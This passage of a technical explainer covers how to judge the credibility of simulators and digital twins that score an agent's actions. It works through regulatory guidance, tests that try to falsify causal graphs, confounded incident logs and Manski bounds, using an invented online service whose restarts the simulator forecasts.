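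The same simulator can therefore need very different amounts of evidence for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two uses of one model of the metal plates that hold broken ribs together. In one, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In the other, it supplements physical tests, which are the main evidence for the decision.

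The question of interest for the invented service could be "If we restart the service now, will it be healthy within an hour?" The ratings below are for a service whose failure stops customers from placing orders.

| | An engineer decides | The score decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The engineer reads the forecast together with live error messages and the state of the database | Software restarts the service whenever the predicted chance of recovery is above 70 per cent |
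| Model influence | Low | High |
| Consequence of a wrong restart | Medium: customers may wait another hour | Medium: customers may wait another hour |
| Model risk | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Goal for validation samples | Several restarts that nobody used for calibration | Enough such restarts for a statistical test, for each kind of failure |

The last row doesn't show how much the work can vary. If 70 per cent of 20 restarts succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a good forecast from a poor one. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 320 restarts, and the team needs that many for each kind of failure it wants to treat separately. Few services fail that often. The team could instead deliberately cause failures in a test copy of the service, but then it would have to argue that the copy behaves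 like the original.

A simulator can have high influence on a decision even when a person makes the final call. The FDA's webinar rates a model's influence as low when a clinician is meant to use other sources of information as well, and high when the model's output alone determines the treatment. If an engineer has thirty seconds, sees only the score and approves every action that scores above 70 per cent, the simulator's influence is high.

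Model risk ratings rest on judgement, and a team that wants to do less checking has an incentive to choose low ones. It would be harder to lower a rating for that reason if the team rated the risk before validation began and someone outside the team reviewed its reasons.

### What official guidance asks for

The FDA's November 2023 guidance extends V&V 40. When the agency published its draft, it complained that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for why their models are credible (Lenz, 2022). The final guidance has nine steps, in which a manufacturer defines the use and rates the risk, plans the evidence and explains why it should be sufficient, and then collects the evidence, reassesses it and writes a report. The FDA recommends that every submission include evidence on bugs, on numerical error and on the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. The guidance doesn't set a required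 level of accuracy, which is decided case by case.

One reason for the extension, which is directly relevant to agents, is that V&V 40 implicitly assumes engineers validate a model with planned, well-controlled bench tests, according to the webinar. Such a test can show, for example, how much a metal implant heats up in a magnetic resonance scanner, which would be very difficult to measure in patients. The guidance also allows validation against animal, clinical or population data, which makes it more widely usable. But comparisons with clinical records can be confounded, because a doctor usually chose the action for a reason, whereas the experimenter chooses it in a bench test.

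The guidance covers models built from physical or other first principles, including the first-principles parts of mixed models, but excludes purely statistical and machine-learned models. A hand-built simulator of a chemical reactor resembles the models the guidance covers, unlike a language model that guesses what an action will cause.

V&V 40 has not changed. ASME's March 2026 list of standards still links to the 2018 edition, along with a new worked example about part of an artificial knee. The most recent official text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the European Union in July 2026. The FDA has also issued it as final guidance. M15 adapts V&V 40's ideas to drug development and also covers machine learning. When influence and consequence have different ratings, M15 allows the more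 influential of the two to determine the overall rating if the developer justifies it, so the table above gives ranges for model risk.

M15 encourages validation with independent data and calls it essential in some cases. It also recommends that developers write down their analysis plan and criteria before they look at the data. The operators of the restart simulator could do the same with little effort. If they choose the metric and the pass mark after seeing the results, they can usually find a combination that the simulator passes.

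Digital twins are harder to validate because both the twin and the real system keep changing. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) concludes that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification must continue throughout a twin's use, and that each prediction should come with a level of confidence. It also calls for research on validation under conditions outside the existing data. Methods for judging accuracy are more mature for some kinds of model, such as equations that describe one physical process, than for empirical models and systems of many interacting parts. An online service with impatient users is closer to the second group. The committee also heard repeatedly that the publicity about digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success.

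### Turning expected causes and effects into tests

General guidance doesn't specify which of a simulator's many behaviours to test. In *causal testing*, experts decide this by drawing a causal graph of how the simulator should behave. Each arrow becomes a test of whether changing one variable would affect another. Testers estimate that effect from existing runs, using the graph to decide which other variables to adjust for.

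In *Reliable Counterparts*, Somers, Clark and colleagues (2022) tried this on a digital twin of an industrial robot arm. They considered two of the arm's six joints and ran the twin 105 times with random starting positions and targets. For each run, they recorded both joints' angles at the start, halfway through and at the end. Their graph contained an arrow from the end position of joint 1 to its halfway position. It also contained an arrow from the starting position of joint 1 to the halfway position of joint 2, because a safe arm should take all its joints into account when planning a movement.

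They then estimated the effect of changing the cause from 0 to each of fourteen other angles. An arrow passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. The arrow within joint 1 passed every time. For a change of 2.8 radians, the estimated effect was −1.45 radians, with an interval from −1.92 to −0.98. The arrow between the joints failed every time, and the same change gave an estimate of −0.14, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.34. Somers and colleagues concluded that the twin plans joint 2's path without regard to where joint 1 starts, and might therefore approve movements that would endanger people near a real arm.

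The finding gives developers a specific place to look, which an overall accuracy score would not. But the conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. An interval that includes zero also includes effects of up to 0.62 radians, about 36 degrees. The fourteen estimates for each arrow are almost exactly proportional to the size of the change, so they look like one fitted slope evaluated at fourteen points. A straight line can miss an effect that goes up in some positions and down in others.

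The arrow that passed is also worth rechecking, because its reported effect is negative. If a joint moves steadily towards its target, raising the end angle should raise the halfway angle. The software may only have subtracted the two values in the opposite order. Either way, a test that checks only whether an effect exists would also pass a simulator that had the direction wrong. A better test case for the restart simulator would specify the effect's direction and rough size. For example, with everything else equal, doubling the number of waiting requests should lengthen the recovery time but at most double it.

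Somers and colleagues ran the twin without a physical arm attached, so they tested it against the experts' expectations. Such a test misses any mistake that the experts and the simulator share, and a correct simulator fails it when only the experts are mistaken. In the first section's example, the experts forgot that users retry failed requests. They might write a test requiring that errors not affect later traffic, and a simulator that represented retries properly would fail it.

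### The actions nobody took

Comparing a simulator with real outcomes is supposed to catch mistakes that experts share, but the comparison is often informal. Cornish and colleagues report that the developers of Pulse and BioGears, two simulators of the human body, checked them against values from the medical literature and the opinions of specialists. Cornish and colleagues also count V&V 40 among several high-level guidelines that are still far from a procedure engineers could run on an actual digital twin.

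Even a more rigorous comparison with the log could not test the simulator's forecasts for restarts that the engineers did not make, because the log has no outcomes for them. The 300 incidents that the experts held back are independent of the calibration data in the sense that validation requires, but the same engineers decided when to restart in both sets. The simulator could assign the right probability to the outcome of every restart among the 300 and still be badly wrong about what a restart would do in incidents where the engineers did not try one. An agent may well propose a restart in those incidents.

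## How is a hand-drawn causal graph tested against data?

Logged data can show that the causal graph behind a score is wrong, even though the log has no outcomes for actions nobody took. Each arrow the experts left out implies that certain recorded variables are unrelated under certain conditions, which a statistical test can check. These tests cover only the graph, so it can pass all of them even if the simulator built on it has badly wrong functions or parameters.

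### What a missing arrow implies

Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third, Z, if knowing X tells us nothing more about Y once we know Z:

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z).

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) gives the example of rain that wets a pavement on which John then slips. Rain and slipping tend to occur together. But if we already know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the chance that John slipped.

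A broken pipe could also wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated, but they become dependent once we know that the pavement is wet, because if no pipe is broken, it probably rained. Knowing a common effect therefore makes otherwise unrelated causes dependent.

The general rule is called *d-separation*. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. A set of known variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

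- The path runs through a known variable M in a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B).
- The path contains a *collider*, a variable M on which two arrows converge (A → M ← B), and neither M nor anything that M affects is known.

If the known variables block every path between X and Y, the graph implies that X and Y are independent given those variables. Geiger and Pearl proved that this rule finds every independence that follows from the experts' list of direct causes.

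Testers often use a shorter list based on the *parental Markov condition*. Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all the other variables that it does not affect, directly or indirectly. Applied to the invented service, whose chain is traffic → CPU load → latency → error rate, the condition works out as follows:

- Traffic affects everything else, so the condition implies nothing about it.
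- CPU load has traffic as its direct cause and affects the other two variables, so again there is nothing to test.
- Latency has CPU load as its direct cause and does not affect traffic. Latency and traffic should be independent given CPU load.
- The error rate has latency as its direct cause and affects neither traffic nor CPU load. Given latency, it should be independent of traffic and also of CPU load.

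Four variables form six pairs. Arrows connect three of the pairs, and each of the other three gives one testable independence.

If all the functions are linear, Chernozhukov and colleagues predict one variable from the other two and check whether the coefficient that should be zero is close to zero. For the invented service, the operators would predict latency from CPU load and traffic, and check whether the coefficient of traffic is close to zero.

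Correlations give the same answer. In a linear chain, the correlation between traffic and latency must equal the correlation between traffic and CPU load times the correlation between CPU load and latency. Suppose that these two are 0.8 and 0.7 in 1,000 separate readings. The chain then implies 0.56 for traffic and latency. If the operators find 0.70 instead, the correlation that remains after accounting for CPU load is

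(0.70 − 0.56) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.33.

With 1,000 readings, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.06. Traffic must be connected to latency in some way the chain omits, perhaps because heavy traffic also fills the network link.

### A hidden fault that the tests can catch

Suppose that an unrecorded network fault sometimes slows requests and makes some of them fail. This adds the path CPU load → latency ← fault → error rate. Latency is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on latency. But the chain implies that CPU load and the error rate are independent given latency, and testing this means comparing readings with the same latency, which opens the path.

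For instance, suppose requests are slow whenever CPU load is high or there is a fault, and faults occur in 10 per cent of hours regardless of load. In slow hours, 10 per cent of requests fail if there is no fault and 40 per cent fail if there is one. When load is high, every hour is slow and 10 per cent of them have a fault, so on average 13 per cent of requests fail. When load is low, only a fault makes requests slow, so 40 per cent of requests fail in slow hours. Among equally slow hours, the error rate therefore depends on CPU load, which contradicts the chain.

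Traffic and the error rate are also no longer independent given latency, because traffic affects CPU load. Latency and traffic remain independent given CPU load.

These failed tests show that the part of the graph that concerns errors is wrong, but they don't identify the mistake. A missing arrow from CPU load straight to the error rate could also make them fail. If a hidden fault is responsible, a function that the experts fitted to predict errors from latency overstates latency's effect, because the fault caused some of those errors. When scoring an agent's proposal to add machines to speed up requests, the simulator would then overestimate how many errors this would prevent.

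### Graphs that the data can't tell apart

Reversing the whole chain gives error rate → latency → CPU load → traffic. D-separation gives the same independences for this graph as for the original, because the same variables block a path without colliders in either direction. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no independence test can distinguish them, however much data there is.

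The original and reversed chains can still give different forecasts for the same action. In the original chain, adding machines to reduce CPU load lowers latency and errors. In the reversed chain, it changes neither, because latency and errors come before CPU load.

Chernozhukov and colleagues give a rule for finding equivalent graphs. We may reverse arrows as long as this creates no cycle and neither creates nor removes a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. For the four-variable chain, the rule gives four equivalent graphs, one starting from each variable.

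The rule also shows which mistakes the data can reveal. As the first section noted, only the arrow from CPU load to latency may be backwards, because requests waiting on a slow database keep the processors busy. The correct graph would then be traffic → CPU load ← latency → error rate, in which CPU load is a collider. Traffic and latency would be unrelated overall in this graph, but they are usually related in the experts' chain, so a test on the log can distinguish the two.

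Data can settle more of the arrow directions in larger graphs with many colliders. In an eight-variable example that Chernozhukov and colleagues take from Pearl, the data leave the direction of only two arrows undetermined. To orient the remaining arrows in any graph, experts need other knowledge, such as which event came first, or they can intervene on a variable and see what changes. *Causal inference of post-transcriptional regulation timelines from long-read sequencing in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2025), a plant-biology paper, tests its graphs for consistency with the data. It calls expert interpretation essential even after a graph passes, because chains and forks look the same in these tests.

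### A graph with every arrow implies nothing

The four variables could have up to six arrows without a cycle. A graph with all six corresponds to

P(t, c, l, e) = P(t) P(c | t) P(l | t, c) P(e | t, c, l),

where the letters stand for traffic, CPU load, latency and error rate. This equation holds for any four variables, whatever caused them. The graph therefore can't fail an independence test, even if every arrow points the wrong way.

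Experts who add an arrow whenever they are unsure make their graph harder to falsify, because it implies fewer independences to test. This may be sensible for forecasting, since the estimated effect of an unnecessary arrow can still be close to zero. But passing the remaining tests is then weaker evidence for the graph, so anyone who reports that a graph passed should also report how many independences it implied.

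It is much harder to show that an arrow the experts drew should not be there. Variables connected by an arrow are usually dependent, but two effects can cancel out. If the invented service automatically adds machines as traffic rises, CPU load may stay the same even though traffic affects it. Concluding from an observed independence that there should be no arrow therefore requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

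Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems, but near-cancellation is a practical problem. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the estimated effect is 0.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The data can't show whether the arrow is absent or only weak.

### False alarms

An independence test at the 5 per cent level should raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no useful test can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. The difficulty is that exact values of a continuous variable such as CPU load almost never repeat, so a test has to compare readings that are only similar. Suppose the operators compare hours in which CPU load was between 60 and 65 per cent. Even within this range, heavier traffic goes with slightly higher load, and higher load with slower requests, so traffic and latency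 will still be related. A naive test may then reject the chain even though it is correct.

More refined tests reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which false alarms became more common as graphs grew. In some settings, the tests rejected up to 20 per cent of the independences implied by the true graph, even after standard corrections for running many tests.

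A count of failed tests is hard to interpret. If 4 of a graph's 20 implied independences fail, the graph may be wrong, or the tests may be unreliable on this kind of data. Software such as the *dagitty* package can list a graph's implied independences and test them, but it doesn't estimate how many failures to expect.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Eulig and colleagues supply a baseline by shuffling the names of the variables while leaving the arrows in place. The shuffled graphs imply as many independences as the original, conditional on as many variables, so the tests should be about equally prone to error on them. The procedure is as follows:

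1. Use the parental Markov condition to list the independences that the experts' graph implies. Test each one on the data and count the violations.
2. Shuffle the variable names many times, and count each shuffled graph's violations on the same data.
3. Compute p_LMC, the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the experts' graph.
4. Compute p_TPa, the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the experts' graph. This step needs no data.
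5. Choose a threshold α, such as 0.05. If p_TPa is above α, the test can't falsify the graph. If p_TPa is at most α and p_LMC is above α, the test falsifies the graph. If both are at most α, the graph survives.

A low p_LMC counts in the graph's favor, because the hypothesis under test is that its node names fit the data no better than a random arrangement would. A low p_TPa means that few rearrangements of the names imply the same independences as the graph, so the data could distinguish it from most of them.

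The invented chain shows why the procedure needs p_TPa. Its four names can be arranged in 24 ways, but only the original order and its reverse give a graph equivalent to the original. The other two graphs in the equivalence class contain a fork, so shuffling the names of a chain can't produce them. p_TPa is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, and the test can't falsify the chain at the 5 per cent level.

If the operators ignored p_TPa, they would reject the chain even if it were true and the tests made no errors. Neither the chain nor its reverse would have any violations, so p_LMC would also be 0.083, which is above 0.05.

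The experts can solve this by adding a fifth variable, for example by extending the chain with an arrow from the error rate to the number of customer complaints. This gives 120 arrangements, of which 2 are equivalent, so p_TPa is about 0.017. Suppose that one of the six independences implied by the longer chain fails. The verdict then depends on how many of the 120 arrangements have at most one violation. If 4 do, p_LMC is 0.033 and the chain passes. If 10 do, p_LMC is 0.083 and the test falsifies the chain.

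Here, "falsified" means only that the graph did not do significantly better than random arrangements, a weaker meaning than elsewhere in this subject. A correct graph can fail this test when data are scarce, though in the simulations this happened only with small graphs and ten observations.

### How accepted graphs and damaged graphs fared

Eulig and colleagues tried the procedure on three real systems. The first two were the proteins that pass signals in human immune cells and the features that determine a car's fuel consumption, and for these they used graphs that earlier researchers had broadly agreed on. The third, a demonstration application on Amazon's cloud, resembles the invented service. They ran it for six days and recorded the response times of its component services, averaged over 20 minutes. A service that calls another has to wait for the answer, so delays spread from the called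 service to the caller. To get the causal graph, they therefore reversed the arrows in the diagram of which service calls which.

| System | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Implied independences that failed | p_LMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 0.031 |
| Cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Cloud application | 39, some without usable data | 40 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

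All three graphs passed at the 5 per cent level, but a tester who expected at most 5 per cent of the independences to fail would have rejected them.

The car graph passed even though half of its implied independences failed, because shuffled versions of it did even worse. The failures may be false alarms or signs of hidden common causes, but the graph may also be partly wrong, since nobody knows the true one. If an agent's action depends on one of the doubtful parts, the fact that the whole graph did better than shuffled versions is not enough reason to trust the action's score.

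Eulig and colleagues tested whether the procedure catches bad graphs by introducing errors into the accepted ones. In one test, they simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. In another, they added, removed and reversed arrows at random. In all three systems, the procedure falsified the graphs on average when the simulated expert knew at most 80 per cent of the variables, or when the number of random changes was at least half the number of arrows, which is about ten changes for the protein graph.

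On artificial data, where the true graph was known, the procedure was less sensitive. At a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, it falsified graphs when the expert knew 60 per cent of the variables or fewer, or when there were at least 1.5 times as many changes as arrows. These results are evidence that the procedure detects graphs with many errors, but they don't show whether it would detect one or two wrong arrows, and a single wrong arrow can reverse an action's score.

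Eulig and colleagues concede that beating random arrangements may seem a low bar for a graph that experts drew, but they reply that many simulated experts and graph-learning algorithms failed to clear it. On the protein data, for example, graphs from two of the three algorithms they tried did no better than random. These failures are a good reason to run the test, because a graph that fails it is a poor basis for scoring. But they don't make passing more informative, since no competent expert would assign the variable names at random. A better comparison is a graph that another expert drew for the same system. If the two graphs imply different independences, testing those would help decide between them.

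### Testing a graph with a single incident

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) describes a test based on how a rare event, such as a sudden surge in traffic, spreads from a known origin. If the graph is right, every variable except the origin should still respond to its direct causes in the usual way, even if the values are extreme.

For each of these other variables, they compute the ordinary probability of a reading at least as extreme as the observed one, given its direct causes. The negative logarithm of this probability is the variable's outlier score. If the graph is right and the variables are continuous, the scores are independent and follow a known distribution. With L variables whose scores add up to S, the p-value is

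p = e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

Here a low p-value counts against the graph, because the hypothesis under test is that the graph is true.

Suppose a traffic surge overloads the invented service. In the experts' chain, CPU load was unremarkable for that much traffic (probability 0.4), as were latency for that load (0.3) and the error rate for that latency (0.5). The scores add up to 2.81 and p is about 0.47, so the incident fits the chain.

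In the reversed chain, the error rate has no causes, so its probability is how often an error rate this high occurs in ordinary hours, which is 1 in 1,000, or 0.001. Suppose the probabilities for latency given errors and for CPU load given latency are 0.4 and 0.5. The scores now add up to 8.52 and p is about 0.009. This one incident is enough to reject the reversed chain, even though no independence test could distinguish it from the experts' chain.

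This is possible because knowing where the trouble began is causal information. A traffic surge whose origin is known works much like an experiment on traffic. If the operators are wrong about the origin, and a network fault occurred at the same time, the test may reject a correct graph. Orchard and colleagues can relax the requirement if they know the maximum number of variables where the trouble could have started. They also warn that choosing an incident because it looks extreme biases the test.

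The probabilities are hard to estimate when a variable has many direct causes, and presumably also when a surge exceeds anything in the log. Orchard and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version for graphs like the chain, in which at most one path connects any two variables. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If CPU load reaches a level seen in one hour in ten, and latency then reaches a level seen in one hour in 10,000, the chance that the load caused this through its usual effect on latency is typically at most about one in 1,000.

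### Repairing a graph after it fails

Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023), in *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, show what can happen after a graph fails. They studied whether continuous integration, the practice of merging and automatically testing programmers' changes at short intervals, reduces the number of reported bugs. They based their graph on 39 published studies instead of expert interviews, and tested it on a year of data from 148 open-source projects, half of which used continuous integration.

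The graph implied ten independences among the measured variables, and five did not hold in the data. Three of these involved a project's age, which the graph related to the frequency of changes, the amount of testing and the amount of discussion only through continuous integration. In the data, these relationships remained after controlling for continuous integration. Soares and colleagues added arrows from age to all three variables, and another from the frequency of changes to bug reports. They also reversed an arrow involving issue type, an unmeasured variable. The new graph failed one of its five tests, so they added an arrow from testing to discussion. The next version passed all four of its tests.

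The arrows from age are plausible, since age can't be an effect of the other variables. However, the fact that the final graph passed its tests adds almost no evidence that it is correct. The five new arrows removed most of the original tests, and the four that remained all involved merge conflicts, which occur when two changes to the code contradict each other. The previous version had already passed those four tests on the same data. The final graph fits the data better than the original, but testing it would require data from new projects.

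The same caution applies to graphs that software builds or repairs. Eulig and colleagues point out that if an algorithm used certain independences to build a graph, those independences can't count as evidence for it. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) therefore runs additional tests on such graphs and reports how many of those tests contradict them. *DMCD* (2026) refines a drafted graph with independence tests but offers no guarantee of recovering the true graph.

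Experts' opinions can also distort the tests. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) avoids this by letting unreliable expert guesses determine the order of the tests but not their results. The operators of the invented service could likewise start with the independences their experts doubt most, but they should apply the same threshold to every test.

### Questions for the people who drew the graph

Tests leave much undecided, so someone also has to question the experts. In 2013, Pitchforth and Mengersen proposed a set of review questions for Bayesian networks drawn by experts. A Bayesian network is a graph that gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. They suggest, for example, checking whether the network resembles established ones from the same field. Eulig and colleagues object that such a review doesn't produce a number, and that many of the questions assume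 there are comparable networks, which may not exist. A new online service, for example, may well have no comparable networks.

The experts can still answer questions about their graph. Geiger and Pearl describe experts as building it by naming, for each variable, the earlier variables that make all the other earlier ones irrelevant. A reviewer can turn this into a plain question for each missing arrow. For the invented service, the reviewer could ask, "If you knew exactly how slow requests were, would knowing the CPU load help you predict errors?" An engineer who has seen network faults might say yes, revealing the problem before anyone runs a test.

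Other questions should cover what the tests can't detect. Could the arrow point the other way, and what would we see if it did? Does anything unrecorded affect both of the variables the arrow connects?

This last question matters most for the arrow from restarting to recovery, because the agent's score depends on that arrow. The hidden network fault was detectable only because the graph had no arrow from CPU load to the error rate. But the experts already expect restarting to affect recovery, so a hidden factor behind both would only make the relationship look stronger or weaker than they expected. For example, the engineers may have mostly restarted the service in incidents that would have cleared up anyway. The log could then show the same recovery rates of 70 and 34 per cent even if restarting did nothing, and no independence test on those two variables would reveal this.

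## What can past outcomes show about a simulator when the actions were not randomised?

In the invented log, a hidden factor, the severity of the fault, affected both the restarts and the recoveries. Half of the 1,000 faults were mild and half were severe. The engineers could tell how severe a fault was from the error messages, but nobody recorded it. They restarted the service in most of the mild cases and looked for the cause instead of restarting in most of the severe ones.

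| | Mild faults | Severe faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Restarted | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Recovered after a restart | 360 (80%) | 60 (40%) | 420 (70%) |
| Not restarted | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Recovered without a restart | 30 (60%) | 105 (30%) | 135 (34%) |

The log contains only the last column. If somebody had restarted the service in all 1,000 incidents, 80 per cent of the mild faults and 40 per cent of the severe ones would have cleared up, which is 60 per cent overall. If nobody had restarted it, 45 per cent would have cleared up. A restart therefore raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points. The gap in the log between incidents with and without a restart is larger, at 36 points, because the restarted incidents were mostly mild and more likely to clear up anyway.

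Suppose the experts tuned their simulator until it predicted recovery in 70 per cent of incidents with a restart and 34 per cent without. It would match the log, but it would overstate the chance of recovery after a restart by 10 percentage points and understate the chance without one by 11.

### A correct simulator can fit the log worse

A correct simulator would predict 60 and 45 per cent, so its predictions would differ from the log by 10 and 11 percentage points. Anyone who chose between the two simulators by comparing them with the log would choose the wrong one.

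Cornish and colleagues give a similar example about cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data don't record pad age. Hard braking therefore seems to work well in the data. A digital twin that represents only cars with new pads fits these data, so it seems more accurate than a twin that represents the whole fleet.

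In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) proposes to validate a digital twin by checking its predictions for the action each person received. The twin uses the same mechanism to predict the outcomes of both actions, so accuracy on the action taken should make its forecast for the other more credible. Laudy explicitly assumes that if the twin's error for the action taken is at most ε, its error for the other action is at most ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for extrapolating. Laudy warns that this assumption can fail without being detected.

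One warning sign Laudy suggests is a twin that is more accurate for people who received the treatment than for people who did not. The wrong simulator would not show this sign, because it matches the log equally well for restarted and unrestarted incidents. Laudy also suggests comparing the predicted effect with the result of a randomised trial. If a large enough trial were available, this would expose the error, because the trial would find an effect of about 15 points instead of 36.

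### Why a longer log doesn't help

The log does not record what a restart would have done in the 400 incidents that the engineers left alone. Given the severity of those faults, 180 of them would have recovered after a restart. In another service, where severity makes no difference and the engineers chose arbitrarily when to restart, 280 of the 400 would have recovered after a restart, and the correct forecast would be 70 per cent. Both services would produce the same log. A log of a million incidents would estimate the percentages in the last column of the table more precisely, but it would still be consistent with both services.

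Cornish and colleagues prove in general that if people sometimes departed from a planned sequence of actions, no amount of data can determine the distribution of outcomes under that plan. Their proof changes only the outcomes that the plan would have had in the cases where people departed from it. Nobody observed those outcomes, so the data stay the same while the correct forecast changes.

So no test can certify a simulator from such data alone. If a test could show that the simulator was interventionally correct, we could read the true distribution off the simulator's output, but the data do not determine that distribution. Cornish and colleagues say this result is standard in causal inference but seems less familiar to people who work on digital twins.

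### What "no unmeasured confounding" would add

Certification becomes possible in principle if we add an assumption, usually *no unmeasured confounding*. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a hospital, where the assumption means that the data contain all the information doctors used to choose a treatment. Any remaining variation in their choices must be random and unrelated to the outcome.

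Suppose the engineers had recorded the severity of each fault and based their decisions on nothing else. The operators could then take the recovery rate after a restart for each kind of fault and average the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60.

They could check the simulator against this figure. But if they had not recorded severity and made the same assumption, they would get 0.70 and approve the wrong simulator. They can't tell from the log whether the assumption holds.

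Random assignment of actions guarantees the assumption. Cornish and colleagues show that it also holds when the recorded history and the action fully determine what happens next, which may be reasonable for some low-level physical systems. They say it will rarely hold for systems with randomness and typical datasets.

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, shows how much the assumption can do when it is true. Cao's method starts from a twin's forecasts and corrects them with its errors on real cases. For a single action, the estimate is

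(1/n) Σ [ m(x_i) + (r_i / π(x_i)) × (y_i − m(x_i)) ],

where m(x_i) is the predicted chance of recovery in incident i, y_i is 1 if the service recovered and 0 if it did not, r_i is 1 if the engineers restarted it, and π(x_i) is the probability that they would restart it given the recorded facts. Dividing by π gives more weight to the kinds of incident in which restarts were rare.

Suppose the simulator predicts a 0.70 chance of recovery for every incident and the log includes severity. The 450 restarted mild faults had 45 more recoveries than predicted, and dividing by their π of 0.9 gives 50. The 150 restarted severe faults had 45 fewer than predicted, and dividing by their π of 0.3 gives −150. The correction is −100/1,000, or −0.10, so the estimate is 0.60. Without severity in the log, π is 0.6 for every incident, the errors add up to zero, and the estimate stays at 0.70.

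Cao tested the method on simulated patients who might stop taking a weight-loss drug. Estimates from four twins fitted to the same data were off by 0.06 to 1.37 percentage points of body weight. After the correction, all four estimates were within about 0.04 points of the truth.

About 11 per cent of the simulated patients had lost a lot of weight without side effects, and patients like them never stopped the drug at that stage, so there were no real cases to correct their forecast with, even without hidden confounding. Cao reports a range for them that depends on how far reality may depart from the twin's equations. The data rejected the exact equations in all 200 repetitions. For allowed departures that the data did not reject, the range contained the true value in at least 99.5 per cent of repetitions. However, the range was 1.7 to 3 points wide, and the true weight loss was only 5.7 points.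 The actual departure also had a form that the twin could represent, which developers can't count on outside a simulation.

### Bounds that hold whatever the engineers knew

Even without any assumption about the engineers' reasons, the log sets limits on the correct forecast. The economist Charles Manski derived them in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) presents the derivation for actions and outcomes of the yes-or-no kind. We split the incidents into those with a restart and those without:

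P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.70 × 0.60 + q × 0.40.

Here 0.70 is the recovery rate in the 60 per cent of incidents where the engineers did a restart, and q is the unknown share of the other 40 per cent that would have recovered after a restart. Since q is between 0 and 1, the correct forecast must be between 0.42 and 0.82. The width of this range, 0.40, equals the share of incidents without a restart. The true value of 0.60 lies inside the range, and would do so however the engineers had chosen when to restart.

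For leaving the service alone, the same calculation gives 0.135 to 0.735. The effect of a restart is then between 0.42 − 0.735 = −0.315 and 0.82 − 0.135 = 0.685, so the data don't show whether restarting helps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that these bounds are half as wide as the range of effects possible before seeing the data, and that they often include zero. They always include zero when the outcome is yes-or-no. The statistician William Cochran used the same idea for missing survey answers in 1953, but abandoned it because the results were often too conservative.

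The bounds are more useful for testing simulators than for choosing actions. If a simulator predicts that 95 per cent of restarts will succeed, but the log shows that the correct figure is at most 82 per cent, the prediction is too high and no hidden factor can explain the difference.

Because the log is a sample, we also need a margin for chance. Cornish and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of independent cases and any distribution of outcomes between two known limits. For a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α, the margin is

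Δ = (y_up − y_lo) × √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where y_lo and y_up are the lowest and highest possible outcomes and n is the number of cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 incidents and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. The upper bound could therefore be as high as 0.863. The simulator's forecast needs a margin too, because it comes from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs, this is also 0.043.

If 95 per cent of the simulated restarts succeed, the simulator's probability is at least 0.907, which is above 0.863, so the test rejects the simulator. If 90 per cent succeed, the probability could be as low as 0.857, so the test does not reject it. With 100,000 independent runs, the simulator's margin would shrink to 0.004, and the test would also reject a simulator with a 90 per cent success rate. But no number of runs or incidents would lead the test to reject the wrong forecast of 0.70, because it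 lies inside the bounds.

### Plans with several actions

When an agent acts several times during one incident, operators can apply Manski's bounds by treating the whole plan as a single action. But few incidents follow a long plan exactly, so the bounds become wide. Operators also can't restrict the bounds to incidents that develop in a certain way. Suppose the plan is to restart the service and restart it again ten minutes later, and operators want to know how often this works when the service is still failing after ten minutes. If an incident had no first restart, nobody knows whether the service would still have been failing ten minutes after one.

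Cornish and colleagues solve this by keeping every case that might belong to the group. In another invented log of 1,000 incidents, the engineers restarted the service immediately in 900. The service was still failing ten minutes later in 300 of these. They restarted it again in 240 of the 300, and it recovered within the hour in 80 of those 240. They did not restart it a second time in the other 60, or in any incident where the service was already healthy.

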